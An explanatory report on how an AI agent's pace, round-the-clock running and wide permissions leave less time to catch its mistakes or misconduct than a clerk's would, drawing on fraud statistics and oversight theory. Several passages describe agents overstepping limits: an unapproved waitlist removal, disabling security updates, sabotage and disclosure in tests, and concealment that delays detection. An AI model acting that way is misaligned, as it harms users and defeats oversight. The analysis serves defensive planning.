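# How speed, nonstop operation and broad permissions change the damage an AI agent can do before anyone notices, compared with a human employee

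## What is being compared

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, not only by writing text. It can edit files, send email, change a database or pay an invoice. Organisations now give agents work that employees used to do, along with the passwords it requires. Employees have always sometimes departed from what the person in charge wants. One easily overlooked protection is that people work slowly enough, and stop often enough, for somebody else to notice. An agent may work much faster, continue through the night and have broader permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes these systems as "intended to operate without continuous human intervention". How much more damage can an agent do, for those reasons, before anyone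 notices and stops it?

Suppose a wholesaler keeps a list of 4,000 suppliers with no backup, and an accounts clerk and an AI agent have the same password to it. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, each mistakes the list for an outdated copy and starts deleting the entries.

The clerk opens each entry before deleting it and gets through twenty an hour. At half past six, after deleting ten, the clerk goes home. On Monday at nine, a supervisor does the weekly review of the change log and sees the mistake. By ten the supervisor has cancelled the password, but the clerk has deleted another twenty entries. Someone retypes the thirty deleted entries before lunch.

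The agent deletes six entries a minute. The firm can rebuild the list from paper invoices as long as fewer than 500 entries are missing, and the agent reaches that limit at 7:23 on Friday evening. The list is empty shortly after five on Saturday morning. The supervisor reads the log at nine on Monday, sees the mistake just as quickly, and cancels the password by ten.

### The room to intervene

The clerk and the agent each carried out a *divergent act*, which is an act by an employee or AI agent that departs from what the person in charge wants, whether through bad intent, error or overreach. Four measures of time describe what followed.

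*Detection time* runs from the first divergent act until someone able to respond recognises it as a problem. It was 63 hours for both. *Response time* runs from detection until the agent or employee can do no further harm, here one hour for both. *Harm time* runs from the first divergent act until serious or irreversible damage is done. For the agent it was 83 minutes. The clerk, left alone and working seven and a half hours a day, would have deleted the 500th entry on Thursday at 11 a.m., 137 hours after starting. The *intervention margin* is what remains:

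intervention margin = harm time − detection time − response time

The clerk's margin was 73 hours. The agent's was about minus 63 hours, and a negative margin means that the damage comes first.

In the example, the time before the mistake came to light stayed the same because it depended on the supervisor's Monday habit, although people often say that speed shortens it. Speed did shorten the harm time, and it allowed 4,000 deletions in a period that would otherwise have held ten. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cyber-security, makes the same point about people who misuse legitimate access: each extra minute means more stolen data or more compromised systems. Fast damage can lead to earlier detection, since an empty list is more conspicuous than a list with thirty gaps. But somebody has to be looking, and the damage may already be complete when they notice it.

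Security engineering has an earlier version of this subtraction, called time-based security, which Winn Schwartau introduced in 1999. Its rule is that a defence works only when protection time exceeds detection time plus response time. In Schwartau's example of a jewellery robbery, if the shop window offers no resistance, the thief has as long as the alarm and the police take to respond, which he puts at 121 seconds. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) built a mathematical model on this rule in *When to Invest in Security?*, with protection time as the time an attacker needs to succeed. Harm time matters so much for employees and agents because someone who already holds the password has no barrier to get past, so the only protection time left is the time the damage itself takes.

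Human attackers, too, often do damage before anyone notices. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches for hacking and malware incidents with usable dates. In the 150 cases with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average. Only four cases had exact times for both discovery and the first data leaving the victim's systems, and in all four the data left first. In one case, data left after two days and the breach was discovered after fifteen. In another, data left after two months and discovery took a year. Four cases are very few, and the database covers malware and hacking in general, not employees in particular. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a person working at human speed will be noticed before doing damage.

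An agent's speed therefore changes the outcome only when detection and response together take longer than the agent needs to do serious damage but less time than the employee would need. The wholesaler's 64 hours fell between those two times. If the supervisor had read the log once a month, the clerk would have ruined the list too. If an alarm had gone off after one minute, the firm would have kept a usable list in both cases, with about twenty minutes to spare in the agent's.

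### Pace, hours and authority

The agent in the example differed from the clerk in speed and working hours but had the same authority. Changing one property at a time shows how much each contributes to the damage.

| Who clears the list | Entries gone by Monday, 9 a.m. | When the 500th entry goes, if nobody steps in | Intervention margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10 | Thursday, 11 a.m. | 73 hours |
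| Clerk's pace, no breaks | 1,260 | Saturday, 7 p.m. | −39 hours |
| Agent's pace, clerk's hours | 180 | Monday, 9:53 a.m. | −7 minutes |
| Agent's pace, no breaks | 4,000 | Friday, 7:23 p.m. | −63 hours |
| Agent's pace, no breaks, password valid for 300 entries | 300 | Never | No serious damage |

An agent that works nonstop over the weekend can lose the list even at twenty entries an hour. Hours matter more than pace in this example, though pace would matter more on a Monday morning with the supervisor at a desk. Employees and supervisors usually work roughly the same hours, which protects an employer because little goes wrong while nobody is watching. An agent that runs all night weakens this protection because it keeps working after supervisors go home.

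The working hours of the people who respond also matter. Farhang and Grossklags describe the co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 and told ground control he had done so. Ground control knew immediately, but the aircraft landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight on weekdays.

Software can run nonstop, but an agent that must ask a person to confirm each step has to wait while that person sleeps. Many products have an auto-approve setting that removes these confirmations. A sponsored post by the training company QA, on the website of the IT governance association ISACA, describes the setting as giving up a safety net for speed.

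The agent's pace also affects its supervisor. *Span of control* is the number of subordinates, or of ongoing activities, that one person can effectively direct. A supervisor might be able to review the work of several clerks who each make twenty changes an hour. The agent makes 360 an hour, as many as eighteen clerks, and could use up the supervisor's capacity by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, written by six agencies, warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. It adds that logging everything does not solve this, because the logs grow long and repetitive and the meaningful entries are hard to find.

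*Delegated authority* is everything an agent or employee can technically do with the access given, whether or not the task needs it. It limits the damage either can do, and working faster or longer does not raise that limit, as the last row of the table shows. The standard way to lower the limit is *least privilege*, the security rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and applied it to every program in an operating system.

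Human employees can have broad permissions too. Terry Childs, principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists his case among its examples of human insiders. An AI agent, meanwhile, can be fast and work nonstop but have narrow permissions, such as a calendar assistant that sees only its own user's meetings. The Directorate and its partners mention giving a calendar bot access to everyone's meetings as a typical mistake.

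In practice, speed, nonstop operation and broad permissions tend to occur together. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that organisations choose AI systems because they process large volumes of data quickly, so "giving them large-scale access goes with the territory". Often nobody decides separately what the agent can access, and it runs with the permissions of the employee who started it. Organisations can change this practice. The security organisation OWASP has proposed a rule of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. In the version that QA describes, the rule limits what an agent may do, how often and where. An organisation could slow an agent down by limiting how often it acts, without changing its permissions.

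Broad authority can delay detection as well as increase the damage an agent can do. The six agencies imagine a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An outsider takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. Every log entry carries the name of a trusted agent with permission to take these actions, so nothing looks wrong.

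### Limits of the comparison

This report compares one agent with one employee in a similar job. A company can also run a thousand copies of an agent, and the damage may then grow because there are more agents, regardless of how fast or how long each one works. Much writing on the subject uses the word "scale" for both the number of agents and the speed and hours of each one, which mixes their effects.

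The comparison also leaves out how often agents go wrong. An agent that errs less often than the clerk may still do more damage when it does err, and an employer choosing between them would need to know both how often each one errs and how much damage its errors do.

The divergence can have any cause. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the Australian gym's rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in its comment on the case. Nobody intended to harm the other customer. The Directorate's earlier guidance describes a more serious hypothetical case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart. Whether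 such an act comes from malice or from a literal reading of the instructions does not affect the intervention margin, except that a person or agent that hides the act will usually extend the detection time.

### Agents as insiders

Security professionals have long used the word "insider" for a person who does damage with access that the organisation provided. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US civilian cyber-security agency CISA, applies the word to "any person" with authorised access or knowledge, and covers carelessness and accidents as well as deliberate harm. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and they remark that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person".

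Pistillo and colleagues take the analogy between AI models and human insiders furthest. They argue that an insider risk requires authorised access and a damaging action. AI models in US government agencies now have that access, and in tests models have taken actions such as sabotage and unauthorised disclosure. They conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. The argument is persuasive about the kinds of harm, and it matters in practice because most official insider programmes cover only people. It does not show that the amount of harm is the same, since the two criteria treat the clerk and the agent at the wholesaler as the same case however much damage each does.

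Martin and Mercer offer a finer set of variables: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence, to which they add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. "Access" covers authority, but none of the variables covers pace or working hours ("timing" refers to the stage of employment at which an insider turns harmful). They mention speed as one reason an AI insider might be harder to detect, but give no measurements. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) addresses the difference more directly, noting that human insiders depend on motivation and limited attention, while an agent can persist for long periods under valid credentials. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise's Most Dangerous Insider* takes the contrary view that agents are only a faster and larger version of a familiar category. The two views hardly conflict here, because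 this comparison needs to measure those differences in speed and scale.

The analogy also leaves out much of what restrains people. An employer can check a job applicant's criminal record and work history, but Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks carries over directly to an AI system. Employees depend on relationships with colleagues and may face legal penalties, but neither has a clear counterpart for an agent. Some differences favour the agent. Evaluators can run many tests on a model in a day, and most agents have little ability to act on physical objects.

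Official practice has changed slowly. CISA published a revised insider guide on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but its material on AI covers the use of AI to deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who would go further. Rex Booth of SailPoint counts AI agents among the insiders. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust objects to the broad and often persistent permissions that companies give them, and recommends "just-in-time" access, which expires when the task ends. Both firms sell access-management products and so have an interest in this diagnosis, but permissions that expired on Friday evening would have saved most of the wholesaler's list.

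## Theory: how speed, hours and authority set the damage done before detection

The intervention margin shows an employer whether serious damage will come before anyone stops it, but not how large the damage will be. That depends on a rate with four factors:

damage rate = acts per hour × hours active per week × share of acts that diverge × harm per act

Suppose an accounts clerk pays 20 invoices an hour for 40 hours a week, one payment in 200 goes to the wrong supplier, and each wrong payment costs the firm $100. The clerk makes 800 payments a week, four of them wrong, and the firm loses $400. An agent with the same error rate that pays 200 invoices an hour, day and night, makes 33,600 payments a week, 42 times as many as the clerk, and the firm loses $16,800.

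The total depends on how long the errors go on:

loss = damage rate × (detection time + response time), up to a cap

The cap is everything that the delegated authority can reach, such as the 4,000 entries on the wholesaler's list.

The damage rate also determines the harm time, which is the amount of damage that counts as serious divided by that rate. An agent twice as fast as the wholesaler's would have reached the 500th deletion in half the time.

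Authority affects both how much a single mistake can cost and how much can be lost in total. A clerk who may approve payments of up to $1,000 can lose at most that much in one mistake, but with a $50,000 limit the same mistake can cost fifty times as much. Wider authority also raises the cap on total losses, for instance from one department's account to the whole firm's. Pace and hours affect only how fast losses accumulate. Halving an agent's pace therefore gives the employer more time to react, while narrowing its access may keep the loss affordable even if nobody ever reacts.

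A faster worker also reaches its first divergent act sooner. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes wrong in some rarer and more serious way, though the real rate for agents would have to be measured. The clerk would make the first such error after twelve and a half weeks on average, and the agent after about two days. In a two-week trial of both, the firm would probably see six or seven of the agent's serious errors and none of the clerk's, so a short trial reveals more about a fast worker. Speed adds no errors to a fixed amount of work, since 10,000 invoices produce one bad payment on average whoever pays them. The number of errors per year rises only if the firm gives the agent more to do.

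### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that the median fraud by a staff-level employee lasted eight months and cost $50,000, or about $6,300 a month. Suppose an AI agent with the same access diverts money in the same way. If it runs all 168 hours of the week, it works 4.2 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. If we assume it also works ten times as fast, it diverts money at 42 times the employee's rate.

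| Who diverts the money | Loss per month | Time until the loss reaches $50,000 | Loss after eight months, with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, 40 hours a week | $6,300 | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Same pace, 168 hours | $26,500 | 58 days | $212,000 |
| Ten times the pace, 40 hours | $63,000 | 24 days | $504,000 |
| Ten times the pace, 168 hours | $265,000 | 5.8 days | $2.1 million |
| Ten times the pace, 168 hours, executive-level access | $869,000 | 42 hours | $7.0 million |

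To keep the loss at $50,000, the firm would have to detect and stop the agent within 5.8 days. The last row uses ACFE's figure for owners and executives, $20,700 a month, which is 3.3 times the staff rate. This shortens the limit to 42 hours, less than the time an office is empty if it closes on Friday evening and opens on Monday morning.

Response time hardly matters with a human employee, because the three days a firm might take to investigate a suspicion and withdraw access are only about one per cent of eight months. The same three days are more than half of the time available with the faster agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and points out that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. For a fast agent, these figures favour withdrawing access first and investigating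 afterwards.

Executives' frauds lasted 23 months, compared with eight for staff, and their median loss was $475,000, or 9.5 times the staff figure. The loss was larger because executives stole 3.3 times as fast and went undetected 2.9 times as long. If they were caught later because of their wide authority, rather than their seniority or personal trust, then the last row of the table understates the damage an agent with that access could do, because the agent would be harder to catch as well as faster.

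ACFE's monthly rates are median losses divided by median durations, so they do not show whether the money was lost at a steady pace. Its breakdown by duration gives some evidence that it was. Frauds found within six months cost a median of $40,000, those found after 7 to 12 months $100,000, and those found after 25 to 36 months $250,000. Dividing each band's median loss by its midpoint gives $8,000 to $13,000 a month for frauds of up to four years, and nearly $15,000 for those found in the fifth year. Each band covers different frauds, so the figures cannot show what any one fraud would have cost if it had run longer, but they give no sign that losses level off with time.

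### When faster damage brings earlier detection

The calculation so far treats detection time as fixed, but faster damage can lead to earlier detection. Suppose one in fifty wrong payments leads a supplier to complain. On average, the first complaint comes after fifty wrong payments, when the firm has lost $5,000, whether the clerk or the agent made them. The clerk takes twelve and a half weeks to make that many, and the agent takes about two days. Speed doesn't change the loss before the first complaint, because the time to detection falls in proportion to the increase in speed.

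An agent's faster pace increases the damage when a step in detection takes a fixed amount of time. If a supplier takes a week to write a complaint, a human clerk makes four more wrong payments in that week and the agent makes 168 more.

Now suppose nobody complains, and a supervisor checks 100 payments a week at random and recognises every wrong one. With one payment in 200 wrong, the supervisor finds the first after two weeks on average, in the clerk's work or the agent's. By then the clerk has lost $800 and the agent $33,600. With a fixed amount of checking, the expected loss before detection is:

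harm per wrong act × (acts per week ÷ acts checked per week)

The share of wrong acts cancels out of this formula because an agent that errs half as often does half as much damage each week, but the supervisor takes twice as long to find an error. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the number of episodes in a year but not the loss from each one. The employer can reduce that loss by checking more or by letting the agent do less each week.

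Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described the basic difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that when machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. A firm with an excellent off switch can likewise fail to use it in time, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

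Wiener's best example involves little speed, so it supports the loss formula more than a fear of speed itself. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, goes bankrupt with unsaleable bottles, and learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The same could happen at an ordinary factory if its sales figures arrived late enough. Wiener also wrote that such trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, regardless of which is faster.

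Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interrupt it, they should be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. Another option is to automate the checks so that they run at the machine's speed, which is easier now than it was in 1960. *AIR* (2026) describes an automated incident-response system for AI agents. Its safety checks took only a small fraction of the agents' running time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape control, concludes that any workable detection system must use AI, with people judging the cases it flags. Its argument also covers agents that copy themselves, which is a separate problem from speed. Automatic checks can flag a problem months earlier, but if a person has to judge the case, the response time still depends on that person's working hours.

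### How much one supervisor can watch

Because the amount of checking matters so much, it also matters how much one person can do. The best-known attempt by management writers to work this out for human subordinates is a formula that the consultant V. A. Graicunas published in 1933. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it.

Graicunas argued that a manager counts only the subordinates and overlooks the relationships among them. With two subordinates, the manager deals with each one alone, with each in the presence of the other, and with what each thinks of the other. That already makes six relationships. For *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) relationships between one subordinate and another, and *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) with groups, counting a group once for each member who might take the lead in it. The total is:

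*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100, and twelve give 24,708. Adding a fifth subordinate therefore increases the workforce by 25 per cent and the number of relationships by 127 per cent. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and preferably four.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. The same chapter includes a method that counts fewer relationships, giving 21 for four subordinates and 4,161 for twelve. The limit of four also assumes that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups. Four subordinates produce exactly those numbers, so Graicunas assumed the limit rather than deriving it.

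In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), Herbert Simon argued that the accepted principles of administration come in contradictory pairs, like proverbs, with nothing in the theory to show which one applies. For example, one principle is to keep the span of control small, but that requires more levels of management, and another principle is to keep the levels few. A later mathematical model, *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, treats the choice of span as a trade-off between wages and the cost of delayed decisions. In this model, the best span is generally larger at lower levels of the hierarchy, but the difference between levels shrinks as saving time becomes more important.

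Graicunas made an exception for routine work in which subordinates' tasks do not affect one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise excludes the lowest level of supervision in business, where managers control repetitive work through individual output figures. The exception covers an agent that pays unrelated invoices, whose totals a supervisor can watch, but not an agent that changes both a database and the programs that read it, because a change that is harmless alone may do damage when combined with another.

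The fastest-growing part of the formula reflects how people behave in groups and has no obvious counterpart in one agent's tasks, but the part that counts pairs does. With ten unfinished changes that might affect one another, a reviewer has 90 possible effects of one change on another to check. With a hundred, there are 9,900. If a faster agent has more such changes open at once, the reviewer's work can grow faster than the agent's output.

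What does an overloaded supervisor do? According to Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, such a supervisor approves things. The two economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a person in charge (the "principal") and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. With probability *E* the principal finds out and picks the project that suits the principal best, worth *B*. If the principal does not find out but the subordinate does, which has probability *e*, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite and the principal accepts it. That project is worth α*B* on average, where α is higher the more closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of the principal's own effort, the expected profit is:

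*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

Suppose *B* is $100, α is 0.7, and the subordinate is always informed. A supervisor who understands eight proposals out of ten makes $94 per project on average, and one who understands only one in ten makes $73. Between the first case and the second, the share of decisions that the subordinate really makes rises from 20 to 90 per cent without any change in the rules.

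Aghion and Tirole give two reasons why a principal might investigate a subordinate's proposals less, and a fast AI agent could easily create both conditions. When a principal has more to supervise, giving attention to each item becomes harder. Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a project loses its value, the shorter the investigation, and a principal who trusts the subordinate enough does not investigate at all. An agent that makes many proposals an hour adds to the load, and the time it spends waiting for an answer looks wasted.

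In their model, a firm does best when the principal is somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect less interference work harder to find good projects. This depends on the motives of human employees, and an AI agent probably does not need such encouragement. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their case from embezzlement and similar misconduct, where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong and closer monitoring simply improves behaviour. Approving a proposal without understanding it makes sense in their model because the subordinate's favourite project never loses the principal money. But a supervisor who does not understand a proposal that might erase customer records should refuse it.

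They also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without permission and the principal may stop the project later at a cost. This closely resembles auto-approve. The principal intervenes only when more is at stake than the reversal costs, which is reasonable as long as reversal is still possible, but when the intervention margin is negative, it is too late.

### The pace of the surroundings

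The factor of 42 in the worked example also requires every step of the fraud to speed up, which is often impossible. If the payroll system pays salaries once a month, an invented employee receives one salary a month, however quickly the agent fills in the form. If half the time each act takes is spent waiting for something the agent can't speed up, an agent that works ten times as fast completes only 1.8 times as many acts, and an infinitely fast one would complete only twice as many. In general, with *w* as the share of time spent waiting and *k* as the agent's speed advantage, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *k*). Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

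In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of speed. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his "speed superintelligence" as a system that could do what a human does, but faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed and without breaks, the employee's eight-month fraud would take about eight minutes. If someone needed an hour to respond, the system would have the equivalent of 10,000 working hours, or about five years of a full-time job.

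Bostrom adds that such a mind could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. But thinking faster doesn't make the cup fall faster or a bank transfer clear sooner. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports a similar objection by the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much because it would soon have to wait for slower processes. Damage often has to wait for these processes too. The objection is weakest for acts entirely inside software, such as deleting files or copying data, which involve little waiting.

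*Superintelligence 5* also distinguishes working faster from adding workers, using the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times as fast, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. More copies of an agent can replace a faster agent only when the work divides into independent parts.

The speed of the damage sometimes depends on the system the agent acts on. The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when its processes cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order and there is little slack. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of tight coupling and a university as an example of loose coupling, since a university can retract or postpone a mistaken decision. An agent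 that wrongly opens a dam's gates releases water at once. An agent may wrongly admit 500 students in seconds, but staff have the whole summer to notice before the term starts.

Warning time matters in the same way when no AI agent is involved. Perrow compares two dam failures. People below the Vaiont dam in Italy had no warning, and 3,000 died. People below the Teton dam in the United States had a few hours' warning, and only a few died.

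Perrow argues more broadly that systems which are both tightly coupled and complex will eventually have accidents nobody could have foreseen, because small failures combine in unexpected ways. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators could have handled each of the four failures separately. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. High Reliability theorists, a rival school, put more trust in training and learning from experience, and they disagree with Perrow about whether such accidents are inevitable. The comparison between an employee and an agent does not depend on who is right. It relies only on Perrow's idea that coupling limits the time for intervention, and that people can sometimes loosen it. For example, air traffic became less tightly coupled when controllers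 could keep aircraft apart with separation rules and narrow routes. Similarly, a bank that holds each large payment for a day lengthens the harm time without slowing the agent.

Tight coupling can also cause losses that the loss formula misses, because the formula only counts damage until the agent stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that once effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source may leave the earlier consequences in place. If an agent sends customers a wrong price list, they may keep ordering from it after the firm has switched the agent off. The full loss therefore includes any effects the firm cannot undo, and a fast agent can set off more of them before anyone responds.

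### Where pace matters little

Some damage takes a single act. If an administrator or an agent deletes the only copy of a database with one command, nobody has time to intervene, and the intervention margin is negative for both. A faster agent may do this sooner, but the damage is no worse. A backup or narrower authority helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person approves in advance and the machine may then take at full speed. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine needs approval for any other action, or cannot take it at all. People then don't have to react faster than the agent, because the envelope limits what it can do in the time they need to respond.

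A deliberate wrongdoer may also choose to go slowly. If the firm reviews every account that pays out more than $2,000 a week, a careful thief takes $1,900, however fast it could work, and the loss depends on how long the theft goes on. Most human fraudsters try to hide. ACFE found no concealment in only 11 per cent of its cases. The worked example is therefore too pessimistic about an agent that steals carefully, and the formula fits errors and overreach better, because in those cases nobody is holding back to avoid notice. Speed might still help a careful agent hide its theft. In 28 per cent of the ACFE cases the fraudster created false electronic documents, which takes a person time and might take an agent seconds. This would lengthen the time to detection without changing the damage rate.

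Finally, each act may look normal, like those of the purchasing agent whose log entries all carried a trusted name. Checking ten times as many of these acts may not help, because detection depends on something else, such as an audit or a tip from a colleague. The rate of loss may also have little effect on how soon a fraud is discovered. In ACFE's figures, financial statement fraud cost its victims $41,700 a month, more than any other type, and also lasted longest, at 24 months. Theft of cash on hand cost $2,200 a month and was discovered after nine months. This comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because different people commit these frauds and executives have more means of hiding theirs. Still, it makes it unsafe to assume that a large loss will attract attention by itself.

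Pace still multiplies the loss before detection. With a yearly audit as the only check, the fast staff-level agent in the example could take $3.2 million before the auditors arrived. If its account held only $100,000, the money would be gone in less than two weeks and the loss would not grow for the rest of the year.

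## Fraud records: how long human misconduct lasts and what it costs

The eight months and $50,000 in the worked example came from real thefts by employees. Fraud leaves better records than most workplace misconduct because the victim can count the missing money and an investigator can usually work out when the theft began. ACFE's 2026 study, which the association believes is the largest of its kind, covers 143 countries and territories. All of its cases involve deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal gain. The figures therefore exclude honest mistakes and well-meant overreach, which are also divergent acts.

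ACFE gathered the cases through an online survey of certified fraud examiners between July and September 2025. It asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

The study asked each examiner for only their largest case, which pushes the losses up, since 29 per cent of them had investigated more than twenty frauds in the previous two years. The effect on the durations is harder to judge. The study leaves out frauds that nobody has noticed, some of which may have run for decades, but it also leaves out short ones that never reach an examiner, such as a padded expense claim that a manager spots after a week and settles privately. It therefore describes frauds serious enough to reach a professional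 investigator, and 43 per cent of them come from the United States and Canada.

### What a typical fraud costs

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000. The average loss was $1,457,000 because a few frauds were very large. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000, while the 5 per cent that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. ACFE puts the overall rate of loss at $9,400 a month, slightly more than the $8,700 from dividing the median loss by the median duration.

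In the study, 56 per cent of victims recovered none of their money and only 15 per cent recovered all of it. A theft therefore does irreversible damage almost from the start, and the harm time depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. A small firm that can absorb a $20,000 loss would have to stop a typical fraud within about nine weeks. If detection takes twelve months, the firm's intervention margin is about minus ten months, even without an AI agent.

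People who steal from their employers usually do so for months before anyone notices, and the damage is limited by how little they take each month. An employer who gives a clerk's job to an agent therefore isn't giving up a reliable safeguard against hidden theft. Employers have become somewhat quicker at noticing fraud. Its median duration fell from 18 months in ACFE's 2016 edition to 12 in the 2022 edition, and has stayed there since.

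### What wider authority adds

Fraud records can't directly show how speed or nonstop work changes the damage, because no employee works ten times as fast as a colleague for 168 hours a week. But ACFE sorts cases by the perpetrator's position, which allows a rough test of the effect of authority.

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
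| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Managers fall between staff and executives on both measures, so wider authority again goes with faster losses and later detection. Managers stole 1.4 times as fast as staff and went undetected 1.75 times as long, so time explains more of the difference in losses. Speed explains more of the difference between managers and executives, who stole 2.3 times as fast as managers and went undetected 1.6 times as long.

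An agent with an executive's permissions might not repeat this pattern, because senior people have often also worked for the organisation longer and know which checks nobody carries out. Perpetrators with less than a year's service caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. An agent could have permissions in its first week that an employee would have needed ten years to get.

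Executives also have power over the people who might report them. In the study, 12 per cent of owners and executives went unpunished, compared with 2 per cent of staff, and employers dismissed 52 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of staff. Some of the 23 months probably reflects employees' fear of being sacked for reporting an executive, which would not protect an agent because it cannot sack anyone.

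Part of the gap comes from how ACFE counts losses. When someone falsifies a company's accounts, the real loss falls on many investors and lenders and is hard to estimate, so the study counts the full misstatement as the loss. This inflates the monthly figure for executives, because 20 per cent of cases from executive and upper management involve such falsification, compared with 6 per cent of all cases.

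Executives' frauds also cost more because executives have access to larger sums. The comparison with AI agents doesn't need to correct for this, because such access is part of delegated authority, and an agent with payment rights over large contracts would have it too.

The figures by department do slightly more to separate the effect of access from that of rank. The median loss was $50,000 for perpetrators in customer service, $150,000 in information technology and $164,000 in accounting, where employees have broad access to assets and financial records. But each department includes both junior and senior people, and ACFE mostly breaks the cases down by one characteristic at a time, so its tables don't show how much of the gap would remain between two people of equal rank and length of service. The records are better evidence that broader access increases losses than of how much it increases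 them.

Group frauds also suggest that faster losses do not by themselves lead to earlier detection. Groups of three or more took $27,000 a month, almost six times the $4,600 taken by a lone perpetrator, yet both kinds of fraud lasted a median of 12 months. The comparison is imperfect, because additional thieves resemble additional copies of an agent more than a faster agent, and because they can approve one another's false documents, which a lone thief cannot.

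### How the frauds came to light

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
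| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Together, the quickest methods found only one fraud in twenty. Even six months is more than thirty times as long as the 5.8 days the firm in the worked example had to stop the fast agent.

These durations measure how long the frauds ran before they were detected, not how quickly each detection method works once there is something to find. A fraud caught by a program that scans every payment overnight may still have run for seven months, because the thief kept each payment ordinary or because the firm only installed the program in the sixth month. Faster theft would trigger some checks sooner, such as an alarm on a running total, but it would not bring forward a yearly audit. The medians are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent would go undetected, but they show that ordinary checks can miss a careful person for a long time.

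Tips exposed more frauds than the next three detection methods combined. Employees supplied 55 per cent of tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent. Colleagues can notice how a person lives as well as what the accounts show. In 84 per cent of cases the perpetrator displayed at least one of the warning signs on ACFE's list, most commonly living beyond their means (39 per cent) and financial difficulties (29 per cent). An AI agent that diverts money has no personal spending for colleagues to notice.

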